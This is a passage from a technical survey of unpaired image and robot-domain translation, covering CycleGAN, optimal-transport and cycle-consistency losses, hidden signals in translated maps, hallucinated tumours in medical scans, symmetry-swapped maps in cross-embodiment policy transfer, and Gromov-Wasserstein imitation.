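Their main theorem is that, with sufficiently powerful networks and a small but positive α, the best solution is close to the least-cost pair of maps. Let W² be the lowest average squared distance that any matching map can achieve. The least-cost pair has no mismatch, no cycle error and A = W², so its loss is αW². The best solution's loss can't be higher, and none of its terms is negative, so its mismatch and cycle error are each at most αW² and its A is at most W². As α shrinks and the discriminators become more powerful, the best solution matches the distributions more closely without moving items further than the least-cost pair does, and only the least-cost pair can do both. If α is zero, the argument fails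 and all the perfect maps are tied again.

Xu and colleagues also analyse how the cost and the cycle term interact. If a wrong pair of maps invert each other exactly, altering both by a small amount ε in a direction that shortens the moves lowers the cost in proportion to ε but raises the cycle error only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε, the cost falls by more than the cycle error rises, so training need not stop at the wrong pair, provided that such a direction exists and keeps the distributions matched.

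In the gauge example, the only continuous maps that match the distributions and invert exactly are x + 10 and 11 − x, so a learner near one would have to violate a condition to reach the other. It could therefore stay near the backwards map, 11 − x, even though the correct one has a lower loss. The theorem concerns the best possible solution, and Xu and colleagues say clearly that it does not show that training will reach that solution. In practice, they start with a larger α and reduce it, so that the cost shapes the pairing early on. They keep the cycle term because removing it led to collapse.

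Their experiments, which translated handwritten digits from 0 to 4 into digits from 5 to 9, show why a low cost means little unless the distributions match. The method with the lowest cost, 101, often left the digits nearly unchanged, and a classifier recognised only 39% of its outputs as digits from 5 to 9. CyclOT had a cost of 212, and the classifier recognised 96% of its outputs as digits from 5 to 9. But these tests can't show whether the least-cost map is the intended one, because no particular 7 is the correct translation of a given 2.

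### When the intended map has a simpler or equal rival

De Bézenac and colleagues designed a test in which the correct translation depends entirely on what the user wants. In one domain, 0s appear on the left of the image and 1s on the right, and the other domain reverses this. A translator can match the distributions by changing the digit and keeping its position, or by keeping the digit and changing its position. CycleGAN consistently changed the digit. It therefore scored 99.9% when the user wanted the position kept and 0% when the user wanted the digit kept, even though the training images were the same.

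Least-cost selection with ordinary squared distance gave the same result. To get the other result, de Bézenac and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a digit's position, identified the features it used, and removed those features from the cost. The new least-cost map kept the digit and moved it in 83.4% of cases. The method worked because they had specified, through the cost, which differences to ignore. They had criticised the depth account on similar grounds, arguing that complexity alone cannot capture what a particular task requires.

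For natural images, a user may not know which cost function captures the intended meaning. In Shrestha and Fu's examples, one of the flow-matching systems that turned photographs into cartoons of different people used optimal transport to pair its training images. Two faces can be close in pixels because they share a background or a pose, so pairing images by pixel distance may not preserve identity.

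A preference for simplicity doesn't help when a rival map is as simple as the intended one, as in Galanti and colleagues' own illustration. They consider two parallel line segments with points spread evenly along each, and show that a network with one hidden layer of two units can compute only two of the infinitely many perfect maps between them. These two maps are equally complex, but one preserves the order of the points and the other reverses it. They connect this to a known failure of DiscoGAN, which sometimes translated cars in one pose into cars in the mirrored pose.

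## Maps that merge, hide or invent content

A translator that mirrors every car or permutes every digit loses no information, so a user who discovered the rearrangement could undo it. Other wrong maps are harder to repair. Some merge different inputs into one output, and some pass the round-trip test by hiding information in a signal too faint to see. Others add or remove objects because doing so lowers the loss on the training data.

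### Collapse and the cycle term

A discriminator usually scores images one at a time. If it has learned only what street maps look like, a translator can turn every photograph into the same convincing map and each output will still score well. With further training the discriminator will score that map lower because it appears far too often, but the translator can then switch to producing another map for every photograph. The adversarial loss can therefore be low at many points in training while the translator's output does not depend on its input, even though exact distribution matching would rule out such a translator.

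Xu and colleagues distinguish two failures that are both called mode collapse. The outputs can miss part of the target domain, or the map can send many inputs to the same output. The second failure can occur without the first, as with the two gauges from earlier sections, whose scales run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. The map 10 + |2x − 1| folds the first scale in half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both become 10.4, but its outputs still cover the second scale evenly and the distribution term is exactly zero.

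The cycle term rejects the folded map. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any translator g and return map f,

E[Var(x | g(x))] ≤ E‖f(g(x)) − x‖².

The left side measures how widely inputs that share an output are scattered around their average, and the right side is the squared round-trip error. The inequality holds because f has only g(x) from which to guess x, and the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of all inputs that share that output. For the folded gauge this average is always 0.5, so the squared round-trip error is at least 1/12, or about 0.083. Sending every reading to 10.5 gives the same 1/12, so by this measure the fold is as bad as a total collapse, although its outputs have exactly the right distribution.

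The same problem may also appear in their digit experiment. A rival method with no return map produced recognisable target digits as often as CyclOT did, but about 13% of its recognisable outputs would have had to change class to give the right mix of digits, compared with 4% for CyclOT. The two methods differ in other ways, so the missing cycle term may not fully explain the difference.

### Detail that survives in an invisible signal

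The same inequality is a problem when a correct translation should lose information. A street map draws a roof as a plain block whatever its colour, so many aerial photographs share one correct street map. The left side of the inequality is then positive for the intended map, and no return map can bring its round-trip error to zero. The cycle term therefore penalises the intended map for correctly omitting details such as roof colour.

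Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN can hide details of a source image in its translation and use them to reconstruct the source. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid grey at that spot, yet the network that translated maps back into photographs restored every dot in its place. Amplifying the local contrast of the generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank.

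To find out how much the return translator depended on this pattern, the researchers added random noise to the generated maps and measured the change in the reconstructed photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels in an ordinary image, caused nearly as much change as any noise level they tested. Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies little between neighbouring pixels, had far less effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in the faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible streets and blocks.

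If each colour channel of each pixel can take three brightness levels without a visible change, a 256 by 256 pixel image with three channels has room for about 39 kilobytes of hidden data, enough to store a photograph.

Chu and colleagues also edited a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map made both trees appear in the reconstruction. They could also make the return translator produce a photograph of their choice by imperceptibly altering almost any map. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the two translators were adapting to each other.

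Unlike a permuted digit, a hidden signal is a pattern that real maps don't contain, so a good enough discriminator would detect it and the loss would not be zero. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that discriminators miss the pattern because they never receive a real and a generated image of the same scene to compare.

Bashkirova and colleagues used CycleGAN to translate street scenes from a video game into maps that colour each pixel by object type. In one scene, CycleGAN coloured a car partly as building and partly as tree, but translating the map back still reproduced the car perfectly. Recovering the original image is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct.

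They tested two defences. One adds random noise to the translated image before it is translated back, which masks a faint signal. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction. To measure how much hidden information remained, they replaced every pixel of a translated map with the nearest valid label colour, which removes faint patterns, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose.

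| Method | Label accuracy | Rise in error after cleaning | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT with a cycle term | 12.6% | 2.5 | 245 |
| Trained on matching pairs | 40.4% | – | – |

UNIT and MUNIT translate images between two domains by passing them through a representation common to both. For all three systems, lower values are better in the last two columns.

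The defences removed more than half of the hidden information but raised label accuracy by less than two percentage points. Blocking the shortcut evidently does little to tell the network which labels are correct. UNIT and MUNIT point the same way, since they relied less on hidden detail than CycleGAN did and got far more labels wrong. (The defended systems also used smaller weights on the cycle term. Bashkirova and colleagues tried smaller weights without a defence and got unreliable translations, so the weights alone don't explain the gains.)

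One of their examples shows that the information can instead be encoded openly, in wrong labels. The training set contained no truck painted white and green. With the guess discriminator, CycleGAN labelled the white parts of such a truck as building and the green parts as vegetation, and the return translator turned these labels into a rough likeness of the truck.

As another remedy, Chu and colleagues had proposed giving the maps a fourth image channel to store the lost detail without disturbing the visible map. This addresses the difference in detail between the domains, but that difference may not be the only cause. Bashkirova and colleagues also translated between two computer-rendered actors performing the same actions, where each image has exactly one counterpart and no detail needs to disappear. Adding noise during training still reduced CycleGAN's translation error from 32.5 to 22.2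 and its sensitivity to noise from 6.5 to 1.1.

### Features that are more common in one training set

In the cases so far, the intended map has at least satisfied the distribution term, but it does not when the two training sets contain some feature in different proportions.

Suppose that a share p of the source images show a tumour and a share q of the target images do. A faithful translator leaves every tumour where it is, so a share p of its outputs show one, and the distributions don't match. To match them, the translator must remove tumours from a share a of all images and add them to a share b, with

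p − a + b = q, and therefore a + b ≥ |p − q|.

Suppose tumours appear in 50% of source scans and 10% of target scans. Of 1,000 translated source scans, only 100 can then show a tumour. The translator must therefore erase the tumour from at least 400 of the 500 scans that have one, which alters at least 40% of all scans and makes at least 80% of the patients with a tumour look healthy. If it also adds tumours to the scans of 50 healthy patients, it has to erase 450. The return translator must add a tumour to at least 400 of every 1,000 target scans.

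The cycle term does little to prevent tumours from being erased, because it only requires them to reappear when the scan is translated back. A faint trace in the translated scan is enough to restore them, as it was for the dots on the roof.

This is worse than the ambiguity in the earlier sections, where the intended map had the same loss as its rivals. Here it has a higher distribution loss than a map that falsifies scans, and a better discriminator or a larger dataset with the same imbalance only makes this difference clearer. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) makes the same argument about image content in general. It adds that common quality measures such as FID have the same fault because they also reward outputs whose statistics match the target set, so a faithful translator can score worse than an unfaithful one.

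Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this by translating synthetic brain scans from FLAIR to T1 images. They had 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. For CycleGAN, they kept the source set at 50% tumours and varied the target set from 0% to 100% across eleven levels. For two systems trained on matching pairs, a conditional GAN and a network that minimises pixel error, they varied the proportion in both domains together across the same levels. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each test slice translated by the 33 trained models showed a tumour.

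The classifier diagnosed tumours in a larger share of CycleGAN's translated slices as the share of tumours in the model's target set rose, although the test slices stayed the same. A model trained only on healthy targets removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour targets added them. Diagnoses were steadier for the conditional GAN's translations, but its pixel error still varied with the training mix. The pixel-error network's results changed least, and it failed badly only when it was trained without tumours and then given one to translate.

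The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so its label for a single slice means little. But a constant error rate would not produce a trend across eleven models tested on the same slices. The classifier also missed some of the damage, because the tumour visibly grew or shrank with the training mix even in slices that it classified correctly throughout. The comparison between systems is not quite even, because only CycleGAN was trained with different proportions in its two domains.

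The same mechanism can be useful when the user wants the change. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* describes a CycleGAN trained on normal breast X-ray patches in one domain and patches with lesions in the other. The imbalance in lesions is as extreme as possible, and training produces one translator that adds lesions and another that removes them.

### Recent measurements

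Cohen and colleagues advised against letting doctors interpret translated images but did not want to discourage their use as extra training data. Li, Tan and Tan (2026) show in *Bridging Day and Night* that this use also has risks. They translated labelled daytime driving photographs into night scenes, trained an object detector on the originals and the translations, and tested it on real night photographs. Because bright lights are typical of night scenes, translation models tend to add unlabelled headlights and traffic signals to the background.

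A detector trained only on daytime photographs had an average precision of 8.28 for traffic lights. Adding translations from any of ten earlier methods, some of them diffusion models, reduced this to between 3.45 and 6.49. Yet five of the ten methods improved the average over all nine object types, so a user who looked only at that average could have missed the drop for traffic lights.

Li and colleagues' method penalises any labelled type of object that appears outside the annotated boxes. It also pushes the network's internal features for invented objects away from those of real ones. Using both raised the traffic-light score to 8.55, while either one alone left it below 8.28. Training on real night photographs gave 11.93. Three of the earlier methods had also used the boxes, but only to improve what was inside them.

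Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues compared six translators in 54 configurations in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026). The translators turned images of mouse liver with a routine stain into images with a stain that reveals collagen, the protein that builds up in a scarred liver. The researchers compared the share of tissue that collagen appeared to cover in the generated images with the share on a real slide from the same animal. The average error ranged from 0.8 to 17.1 percentage points.

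Image quality was only a rough guide to this error. CycleGAN's medium and large networks had similar structural similarity scores (0.334 and 0.342, where higher is better), but their collagen errors were 0.8 and 8.5 points. The exact ranking is unreliable because there were only five test animals. The error also compares totals, so a translator could get the amount of collagen right but put it in the wrong place. Both image sets came from the same mice, so unequal proportions probably explain little of the error.

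Siddiqui and colleagues also retrained the best version of each translator ten times from different random starts, to see whether disagreement between the copies could serve as a warning. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.66 with the round-trip error for the five GAN-based methods, but −0.03 for the diffusion method. Even the higher correlations are only limited reassurance, because a translator can produce a wrong image and still recover the original perfectly from it. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* describes a more direct check for a method that makes lung CT scans from different scanners comparable. The check measures how well outlines of the blood vessels, muscle and fat in each scan overlap before and after translation, and it requires no matching pairs.

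Recent results for brain tumours are mixed. Kiani Kalejahi, Danishvar and Rajabi (2026) trained CycleGAN with and without matching pairs on the same dataset in *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*. Structural similarity to the true scan was 0.90–0.92 with pairs and 0.82–0.85 without, and the unpaired version sometimes smoothed away subtle lesions. A newer method in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) kept tumours visible in the examples shown, but some translations between scan types were still poor.

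Some errors come from information missing in the input rather than from the choice of objective. *WFM* (2026) reports a flow-matching system that generally preserved the brain's anatomy but produced too little detail in the cores of some tumours. The target scan shows where a contrast agent has leaked through a damaged blood-brain barrier. Scans taken without the agent do not record that damage, so when a translator receives only those scans, its output there is a guess.

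## State and action maps that preserve dynamics but mix up behaviours

A robot's log records each state with the action taken and the state that followed, so it shows the effects of actions, which a collection of photographs does not. Researchers can therefore require a map between two robots to preserve these effects as well as the frequencies of states. This rules out many of the wrong maps that CycleGAN allows, but a map that exchanges one behaviour for another can still meet the requirement.

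### How dynamics cycle-consistency works

Zhang and colleagues collect movements, mostly random ones, in two domains, which may be two robots or one robot recorded in two ways. Each record contains a state x, an action a and the next state x′, and no record in X comes with a partner in Y. Training has three stages:

1. A forward model T̂_Y learns to predict Y's next state from its current state and action. Its weights then stay fixed.
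2. The state map g, from X to Y, trains against the forward model and a discriminator while the action maps stay fixed.
3. The action maps train while g stays fixed. One of them, h, translates X's actions into Y's, and the other, h′, translates them back. Stages 2 and 3 alternate every 5,000 steps.

The full loss is

L = λ₀ E|g(x′) − T̂_Y(g(x), h(x, a))| + λ₁ (A_h + A_h′ + E|h′(g(x), h(x, a)) − a|) + λ₂ A_g,

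where each A is the adversarial loss for the map in its subscript and the λs are weights. The first term is the dynamics-consistency gap, with the forward model in place of Y's true dynamics. Only actions make a round trip. States have no return map, so the loss relies mainly on the discriminator to stop g from merging them.

The separate stages guard against the collapse to zero and the invalid states described earlier. The dynamics term is meant to rule out the map that shifts every state by one time step.

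Whether the dynamics term penalises a map g that shifts each state forward by one step depends on the data. If a robot always followed one fixed policy, each state would have a single successor. Shifting and then moving would lead to the same state as moving and then shifting, so the dynamics term would be zero. With random actions, each state has many possible successors, and g's output can't depend on which one follows because its only input is the current state.

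### What the dynamics term achieved

In the clearest test, the learner had to estimate a simulated robot's state from camera images. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, FingerSpin is a finger that spins an object, and FetchReach is an arm that reaches for a target. The error is the average absolute difference between the estimated state and the true state, which the simulator recorded but the learner never saw. The policy columns show how well a policy trained on states performed when given the translated images.

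| Task | Error, random map | Error, CycleGAN | Error, full method | Policy, CycleGAN | Policy, full method | Policy trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.18 | 2.07 | 0.57 | −119 | 1,504 | 3,689 |
| FingerSpin | 1.61 | 1.92 | 0.23 | 0 | 341 | 765 |
| FetchReach | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0% | 92% | 100% |

On two of the three tasks, CycleGAN's estimates were worse than a random map's. In a test on a real xArm robot, the learner had 11,000 records from the robot and unpaired data from a simulator. For random movements, the error in the position of the arm's tip was 0.025 with the dynamics term, 0.18 with CycleGAN and 0.30 with a random map.

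In all these tests, however, the actions meant the same thing in both domains, and Zhang and colleagues fixed the action maps accordingly. This is a strong hint, like knowing that p means left in the five-cell corridor. The results in the table therefore depend on both the dynamics and the known actions.

When the robots had different bodies, the learner had to find both a state map and an action map. A policy for the two-legged cheetah scored 6,270 on its own body and 2,471 on a three-legged one, compared with −43 for CycleGAN. A policy for a three-link swimmer scored 366 on its own body and 204 on a four-link one, compared with 14 for CycleGAN.

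Even here, the action maps started as the identity for the joints that both robots had, and the cheetah's extra leg started by copying the hind leg beside it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this starting point does not establish the correspondence, because it performs much worse without further training. That shows the starting point is too inaccurate to run the robot, but not that training would find the right map without it, since even a rough starting point may be enough to choose between a map and its mirror image.

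### Two trajectories that change places

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, give a simple counterexample to the idea that preserving dynamics is enough to identify the intended map. Each of two robots has two recorded trajectories of equal length, A and B. Suppose that A ends at a door and B at a window. The intended map sends the first robot's A to the second robot's A, and B to B.

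Suppose a map sends each step of the first robot's A to the same step of the second robot's B, and each step of the first robot's B to the same step of the second robot's A. Step 8 of B follows from step 7 of B under B's action, so the dynamics error is zero at every step. Under this map, a policy for walking to the door takes the second robot to the window. A map that sends both of the first robot's trajectories to the second robot's A has zero dynamics error for the same reason.

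An adversarial term would detect the map that sends everything to A, but not the one that swaps A and B. The second robot spends half its recorded time on B, and the first of these maps never produces those states, so a discriminator that compares whole populations would detect the difference. The swap produces every state of A and B exactly as often as the real data do, so even a perfect discriminator cannot detect it. The round trip for actions doesn't help either, because the swap is invertible.

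More data makes accidental swaps of this kind less likely. Suppose that step 3 of A and step 5 of B are the same state for the first robot. The swap must send that state to both step 3 of B and step 5 of A, which is possible only if those two steps are also the same state for the second robot. Trajectories in a continuous space rarely meet exactly, but a smooth map must send nearby states to nearby states, which restricts swaps in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 trajectories per domain in most settings, so accidental swaps were probably less of a danger there than true symmetries, which no amount of data removes.

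### Labels on position

When one robot has more legs than the other, it is hard to identify states that match completely, but easy to tell whether the two robots are in the same place. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore ask for labels on an abstraction, a simple property of the state such as the robot's location. Each label is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar two states are in that property. They train a network to predict these labels from pairs of states, then freeze its weights. The state map's loss includes a term that rewards translated states for having a high predicted similarity to the originals.

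They also extend the dynamics term to check several consecutive steps, because small errors in each translated step accumulate over a long movement. Their experiments on robots with added limbs used position along the x-axis as the abstraction and 1,000 labelled pairs per task. The last row gives the original policy's score on its own body.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
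| No dynamics term | −104 | 30 | 298 |
| Dynamics over one step | 659 | 53 | 448 |
| Dynamics over five steps | 1,251 | 65 | 928 |
| One step, with labels | 1,285 | 70 | 969 |
| Five steps, with labels | 1,455 | 86 | 971 |
| Original policy (oracle) | 4,381 | 126 | 992 |

Labels nearly doubled the one-step score on HalfCheetah, but checking five steps without labels did almost as well. A longer check can't remove a swap, because a map with no error in one step has no error in five, so much of the gain from five steps must come from greater accuracy. Labels can also improve accuracy, as Wang, Cao and colleagues point out, so we can't tell from the scores how many swaps the labels prevented, if any.

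The Ant results are ambiguous in the same way. With one-step dynamics, the standard deviation was 470 around a mean of 448, perhaps because some runs found the right map and others a wrong one. Adding labels cut the deviation to 1, but checking three steps without labels cut it to 2, so unstable training is at least as good an explanation.

On a simulated arm, using five-step dynamics and position labels together worked much better than using either alone. One-step dynamics without labels scored −255, where closer to zero is better. Using five steps raised the score to −233, adding position labels to one step raised it to −225, and doing both raised it to −78. The oracle scored −21.

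Labels can rule out only rearrangements that change the labelled property. A left-right reflection of an ant that faces along the x-axis doesn't change its x-position, so x-position labels would not detect the reflection. The reflection is harmless if the task rewards only movement along x, but the labeller has to know this. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels still require domain knowledge or human experts.

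### Symmetries of the dynamics and symmetries of the reward

A symmetry of the dynamics, as in the flipped grid, consists of a map m on the states and a map k on the actions that together preserve every transition. An automorphism of an MDP must preserve the reward R as well:

R(m(s), k(a)) = R(s, a).

A symmetry of the dynamics need not meet this condition, because physics may treat two situations alike while the user prefers one of them.

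One can work out exactly what goes wrong when it does not. Let g and h be the intended maps from X to Y, and let m and k preserve X's dynamics. A learner may find the rearranged maps g(m(x)) and h(m(x), k(a)) instead, since their dynamics error is the same. An agent in X that uses them to borrow an optimal policy from Y will behave optimally, but for the reward

R′(x, a) = R(m(x), k(a)),

where R is the reward the user wanted in X. The two rewards are identical if m and k form an automorphism of the MDP. Otherwise, the agent may pursue the wrong goal with full competence. If a robot's front and back are alike and its reward is its forward speed v, reversing front and back gives R′ = −v, so the agent runs backwards as fast as it can.

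The discriminator can still reject m if the data include more visits to one side of the symmetry than the other, as in the corridor. A robot that moves at random from a symmetrical starting position visits mirrored states equally often, so its data lack this imbalance. Zhang and colleagues present random, task-independent data as an advantage because the resulting maps should serve many tasks. Such data help against the one-step shift, but they also tend to preserve the symmetries that make a map ambiguous.

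In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the source policy makes the four-legged Ant run forwards, and the target task rewards the same Ant for running backwards. The identity map and the reflection that swaps front and back both preserve the dynamics. The reflection is right for this pair of tasks, but the identity would be right if the target task also rewarded running forwards. The dynamics are the same either way, so no method that learns from dynamics alone can choose correctly in both cases.

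The paper's own method learns the map from the target's rewards and adjusts how much it relies on the source model. It relied on the source heavily when it could learn the map, and little when it had to use the identity map.

### Matching effects with an inverse model

Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan (2024), in *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency*, tackle accumulating errors differently. They replace the forward model with an inverse one, I_Y, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that connects them. The new term is

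KL( I_Y(g(x), g(x′)) ‖ h(x, a) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two predicted distributions of actions are the same. They train the inverse models first and freeze them, and they apply the same losses in both directions. The state maps also have adversarial and round-trip terms.

They illustrate the idea with a gripper that moves from left to right in both domains. The loss does not compare the gripper's direction across domains, so if a symmetry reverses both the direction and the action that causes it, the inverse model's output also reverses and the loss stays the same.

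The term is weaker than the one it replaces. In a deterministic domain, x and a together determine x′, so for any state map g, a sufficiently flexible h can compute g(x) and g(x′) and output the same action as the inverse model, which brings the loss to zero. In the corridor, a map that swaps only the first two cells turns the step from 2 to 3 into a jump from A to C. No action makes that jump, so a forward model would give an error. An inverse model still outputs some action given A and C, and h can learn to output the same one. The term can therefore help the state map only through the limits of real networks or the course of training.

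It does seem to help in practice. The last column gives the source policy's score on its own body.

| Transfer | CycleGAN | One-step dynamics | Effect matching | Source policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah to three legs | −66 | 1,362 | 1,981 | 6,773 |
| Swimmer to four links | 8 | 54 | 207 | 302 |
| Ant to five legs | 29 | 671 | 872 | 4,320 |
| Jaco arm to Kinova3 arm | 1.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 45.3 |
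| UR5e arm to Panda arm | 1.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 46.0 |

For the two arms, the gains are smaller than the standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. Scores also vary between papers. On the three-legged cheetah, Zhang and colleagues' method kept 39% of the source policy's score in the original tests, 15% in tests by Wang, Cao and colleagues, and 20% in tests by Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan. The last group used only 1,000 trajectories, which may explain some of the difference.

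Chen and colleagues retested effect matching in 2026. Effect matching was more stable than CMD, a 2023 successor to Zhang and colleagues' method, but scored well below an agent that learned the target task from scratch using its rewards. On the three-legged cheetah, CMD scored −253 and the agent scored 10,986. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to CMD ignoring the target's rewards. They may be right, but either a swapped map or a merely inaccurate one could produce a low score.

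### Whether anyone checks for swapped maps

To distinguish a swap from ordinary inaccuracy, researchers need some states whose true counterparts they know, though they don't have to use these states in training. Few of the experiments on robots with different bodies include such a check.

| Experiment | What the researchers checked | Would a swap show? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, images to states | True simulator states | Yes |
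| Zhang and colleagues, added limbs | Task score | Only as a low score |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues, added limbs | Task score | Only as a low score |
| Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan, cheetah and ant | Position before and after translation | If it changes position |
| Wang, Bhatt and colleagues, one arm, two state formats | True position of the gripper | Yes |
| Watahiki and colleagues, point robot in a maze | Retrieval of the true partner | Yes |

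Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan added the robots' coordinates to the observations and assumed that a correct translation leaves those coordinates unchanged. Checking this would reveal a map that reverses the direction of travel, but not one that swaps two legs.

The last two experiments use methods that map both robots into a common latent space, an internal code on which a single policy can act. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation Skill Transfer using Latent Space Alignment*, Wang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) train this space and its dynamics on one arm, freeze them, and then fit a second arm to them without paired data. In the experiment with a ground truth, both domains used the same arm, but one recorded the gripper's position and the other the joint angles. The error was 0.7 cm with the dynamics loss, 4.7 cm without it and 0.3 cm with paired data. A swapped map could hardly have an error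 as low as 0.7 cm, but the actions were again identical in the two domains.

They had no such check for different arms. A simulated Panda policy for lifting a cube scored 122 on a Sawyer arm, compared with 181 for a policy trained directly on the Sawyer. On a real xArm6, the lifting policy succeeded in seven of ten attempts and a pick-and-place policy in six. The failures were collisions and dropped objects, which seem more likely to come from imprecision than from exchanged behaviours.

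In *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning*, Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues (2024) built a more demanding test. Two point-shaped robots move through the same maze, but one has its x and y coordinates swapped and its actions reversed, so a learner that leaves states and actions unchanged is wrong. The researchers encode 1,000 matching states from each domain and count how often a state's nearest neighbour is its true partner. Their definition of a shared structure also requires rewards to match, and their method learns from expert demonstrations with task labels.

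In the larger maze, Watahiki and colleagues' basic method reached the goal in 93% of attempts. The rate was 42% for Kim and colleagues' method, which translates states and actions directly, and 62% for a method based on CycleGAN. In a smaller maze, the CycleGAN-based method did best, with 100% compared with 48% for Watahiki and colleagues' method. When the second robot was a four-legged ant, both translation methods almost always failed, while the shared-space approach succeeded in about half of the attempts or more. Watahiki and colleagues also found that a discriminator could make the two robots' codes overlap while scrambling their internal arrangement. They got better results with a gentler measure of the difference between distributions.

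Research on unpaired robot data has continued. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) lists later methods for domains that differ in representation or dynamics, including one from 2025. *World Translation* (2026) applies CycleGAN-style translation to learned features of a robot's dynamics to bring simulation closer to reality. It assumes that one can identify the effect of hidden influences from the observed transitions. This assumption applies to each domain separately and does not make the map between domains unique.

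*What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) shows that the ambiguity also affects shared codes for motion data. In its example, two identical data formats each have an encoder that reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs, and a decoder that undoes this. The data follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, so the codes have the same distribution whichever rearrangement each format uses. Round trips also score equally well. But if the two formats use different rearrangements, encoding a motion in one and decoding it in the other returns the wrong motion. With three coordinates there are 48 possible rearrangements, and only one matches the rearrangement used by the other format. The paper presents this as an ambiguity in the objectives and does not claim that trained networks end up with mismatched codes.

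*UMI-Bridge* (2026) provides experimental evidence that good prediction can leave the meaning of actions unclear. It combines videos of people handling objects with recordings made for training robots. One model learned its own code for actions only by predicting what happens next, while the full model also learned from recorded actions. The prediction-only model had the best prediction score, 0.589, compared with 0.476 for the full model. But when the researchers decoded real wrist movements from the codes, its errors were 0.295 and 0.373, about three times the full model's 0.092 and 0.117. The researchers also tested correspondence directly by checking whether a clip from one source retrieved its partner from another. Training on paired clips improved this retrieval beyond what a shared network and recorded actions had achieved.

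## Matching by distances and the mirror-image solution

Methods that match dynamics need records of what each robot's actions do. Distance matching can work without them, because it needs only a sample of states from each domain and a way to measure the distance between two states in the same domain. But a reflection preserves every distance, so the mirror image of a correct match scores just as well unless something else in the data rules it out.

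### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport usually starts from a cost for matching each x in X with each y in Y. If x is a list of joint angles and y is a camera image, there may be no sensible cost. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by comparing distances within X with distances within Y.

The matching u(x, y) in its formula, called a coupling, is a table with a row for each item of X and a column for each item of Y. Each row must add up to the frequency of its x, and each column to the frequency of its y, so every coupling matches the two distributions exactly. An item may have several partners. If two matches are drawn at random from the table, x with y and x′ with y′, the best coupling minimises the average squared difference between the distance from x to x′ and the distance from y to y′.

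In the five-cell corridor, the intended map and its mirror image both cost 0, while exchanging only cells 1 and 2 costs 0.48.

Facundo Mémoli proved that the distance is zero exactly when some isometry carries one space to the other and preserves the frequencies, a result restated in *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025). *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026) adds that every optimal coupling then comes from such an isometry. The optimal couplings therefore correspond one to one with the symmetries of the space. Even two equally likely points have two optimal couplings, the identity and the swap. Unequal frequencies can remove a symmetry, as when the agent spends more time at one end of the corridor than at the other.

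### Imitation from a single demonstration

Fickinger and colleagues built an imitation method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL), on this distance. An expert demonstrates a task once, and an agent with a different body must learn it without a reward or matching pairs.

The method compares policies through their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy π records how often the policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

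ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s),

where the sum runs over time steps t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The distance between two policies is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between their occupancy measures.

To reduce this distance directly, the agent would need to differentiate through the physics of its world. GWIL uses a pseudo-reward instead, so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the work. For a state-action pair z of the agent, it is

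r(z) = −(1/ρ(z)) · Σ |d_E(w, w′) − d_A(z, z′)|² u*(w, z) u*(w′, z′),

where d_E and d_A are the expert's and agent's distances, u* is the best coupling, and the sum runs over the expert's pairs w and w′ and the agent's pairs z′. The formula charges each z for its own part in the mismatch. If the coupling in the corridor exchanged cells 1 and 2, for example, each of those two cells would have a pseudo-reward of −0.6 and each of the other three −0.4. The average is −0.48, which is minus the total cost.

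In each training iteration, the agent acts for one episode, and a solver finds the coupling between that episode and the demonstration. Each step of the episode then gets its pseudo-reward, and the agent updates its policy. In practice, every step has equal weight, without the discount.

### Optimal only up to isometry

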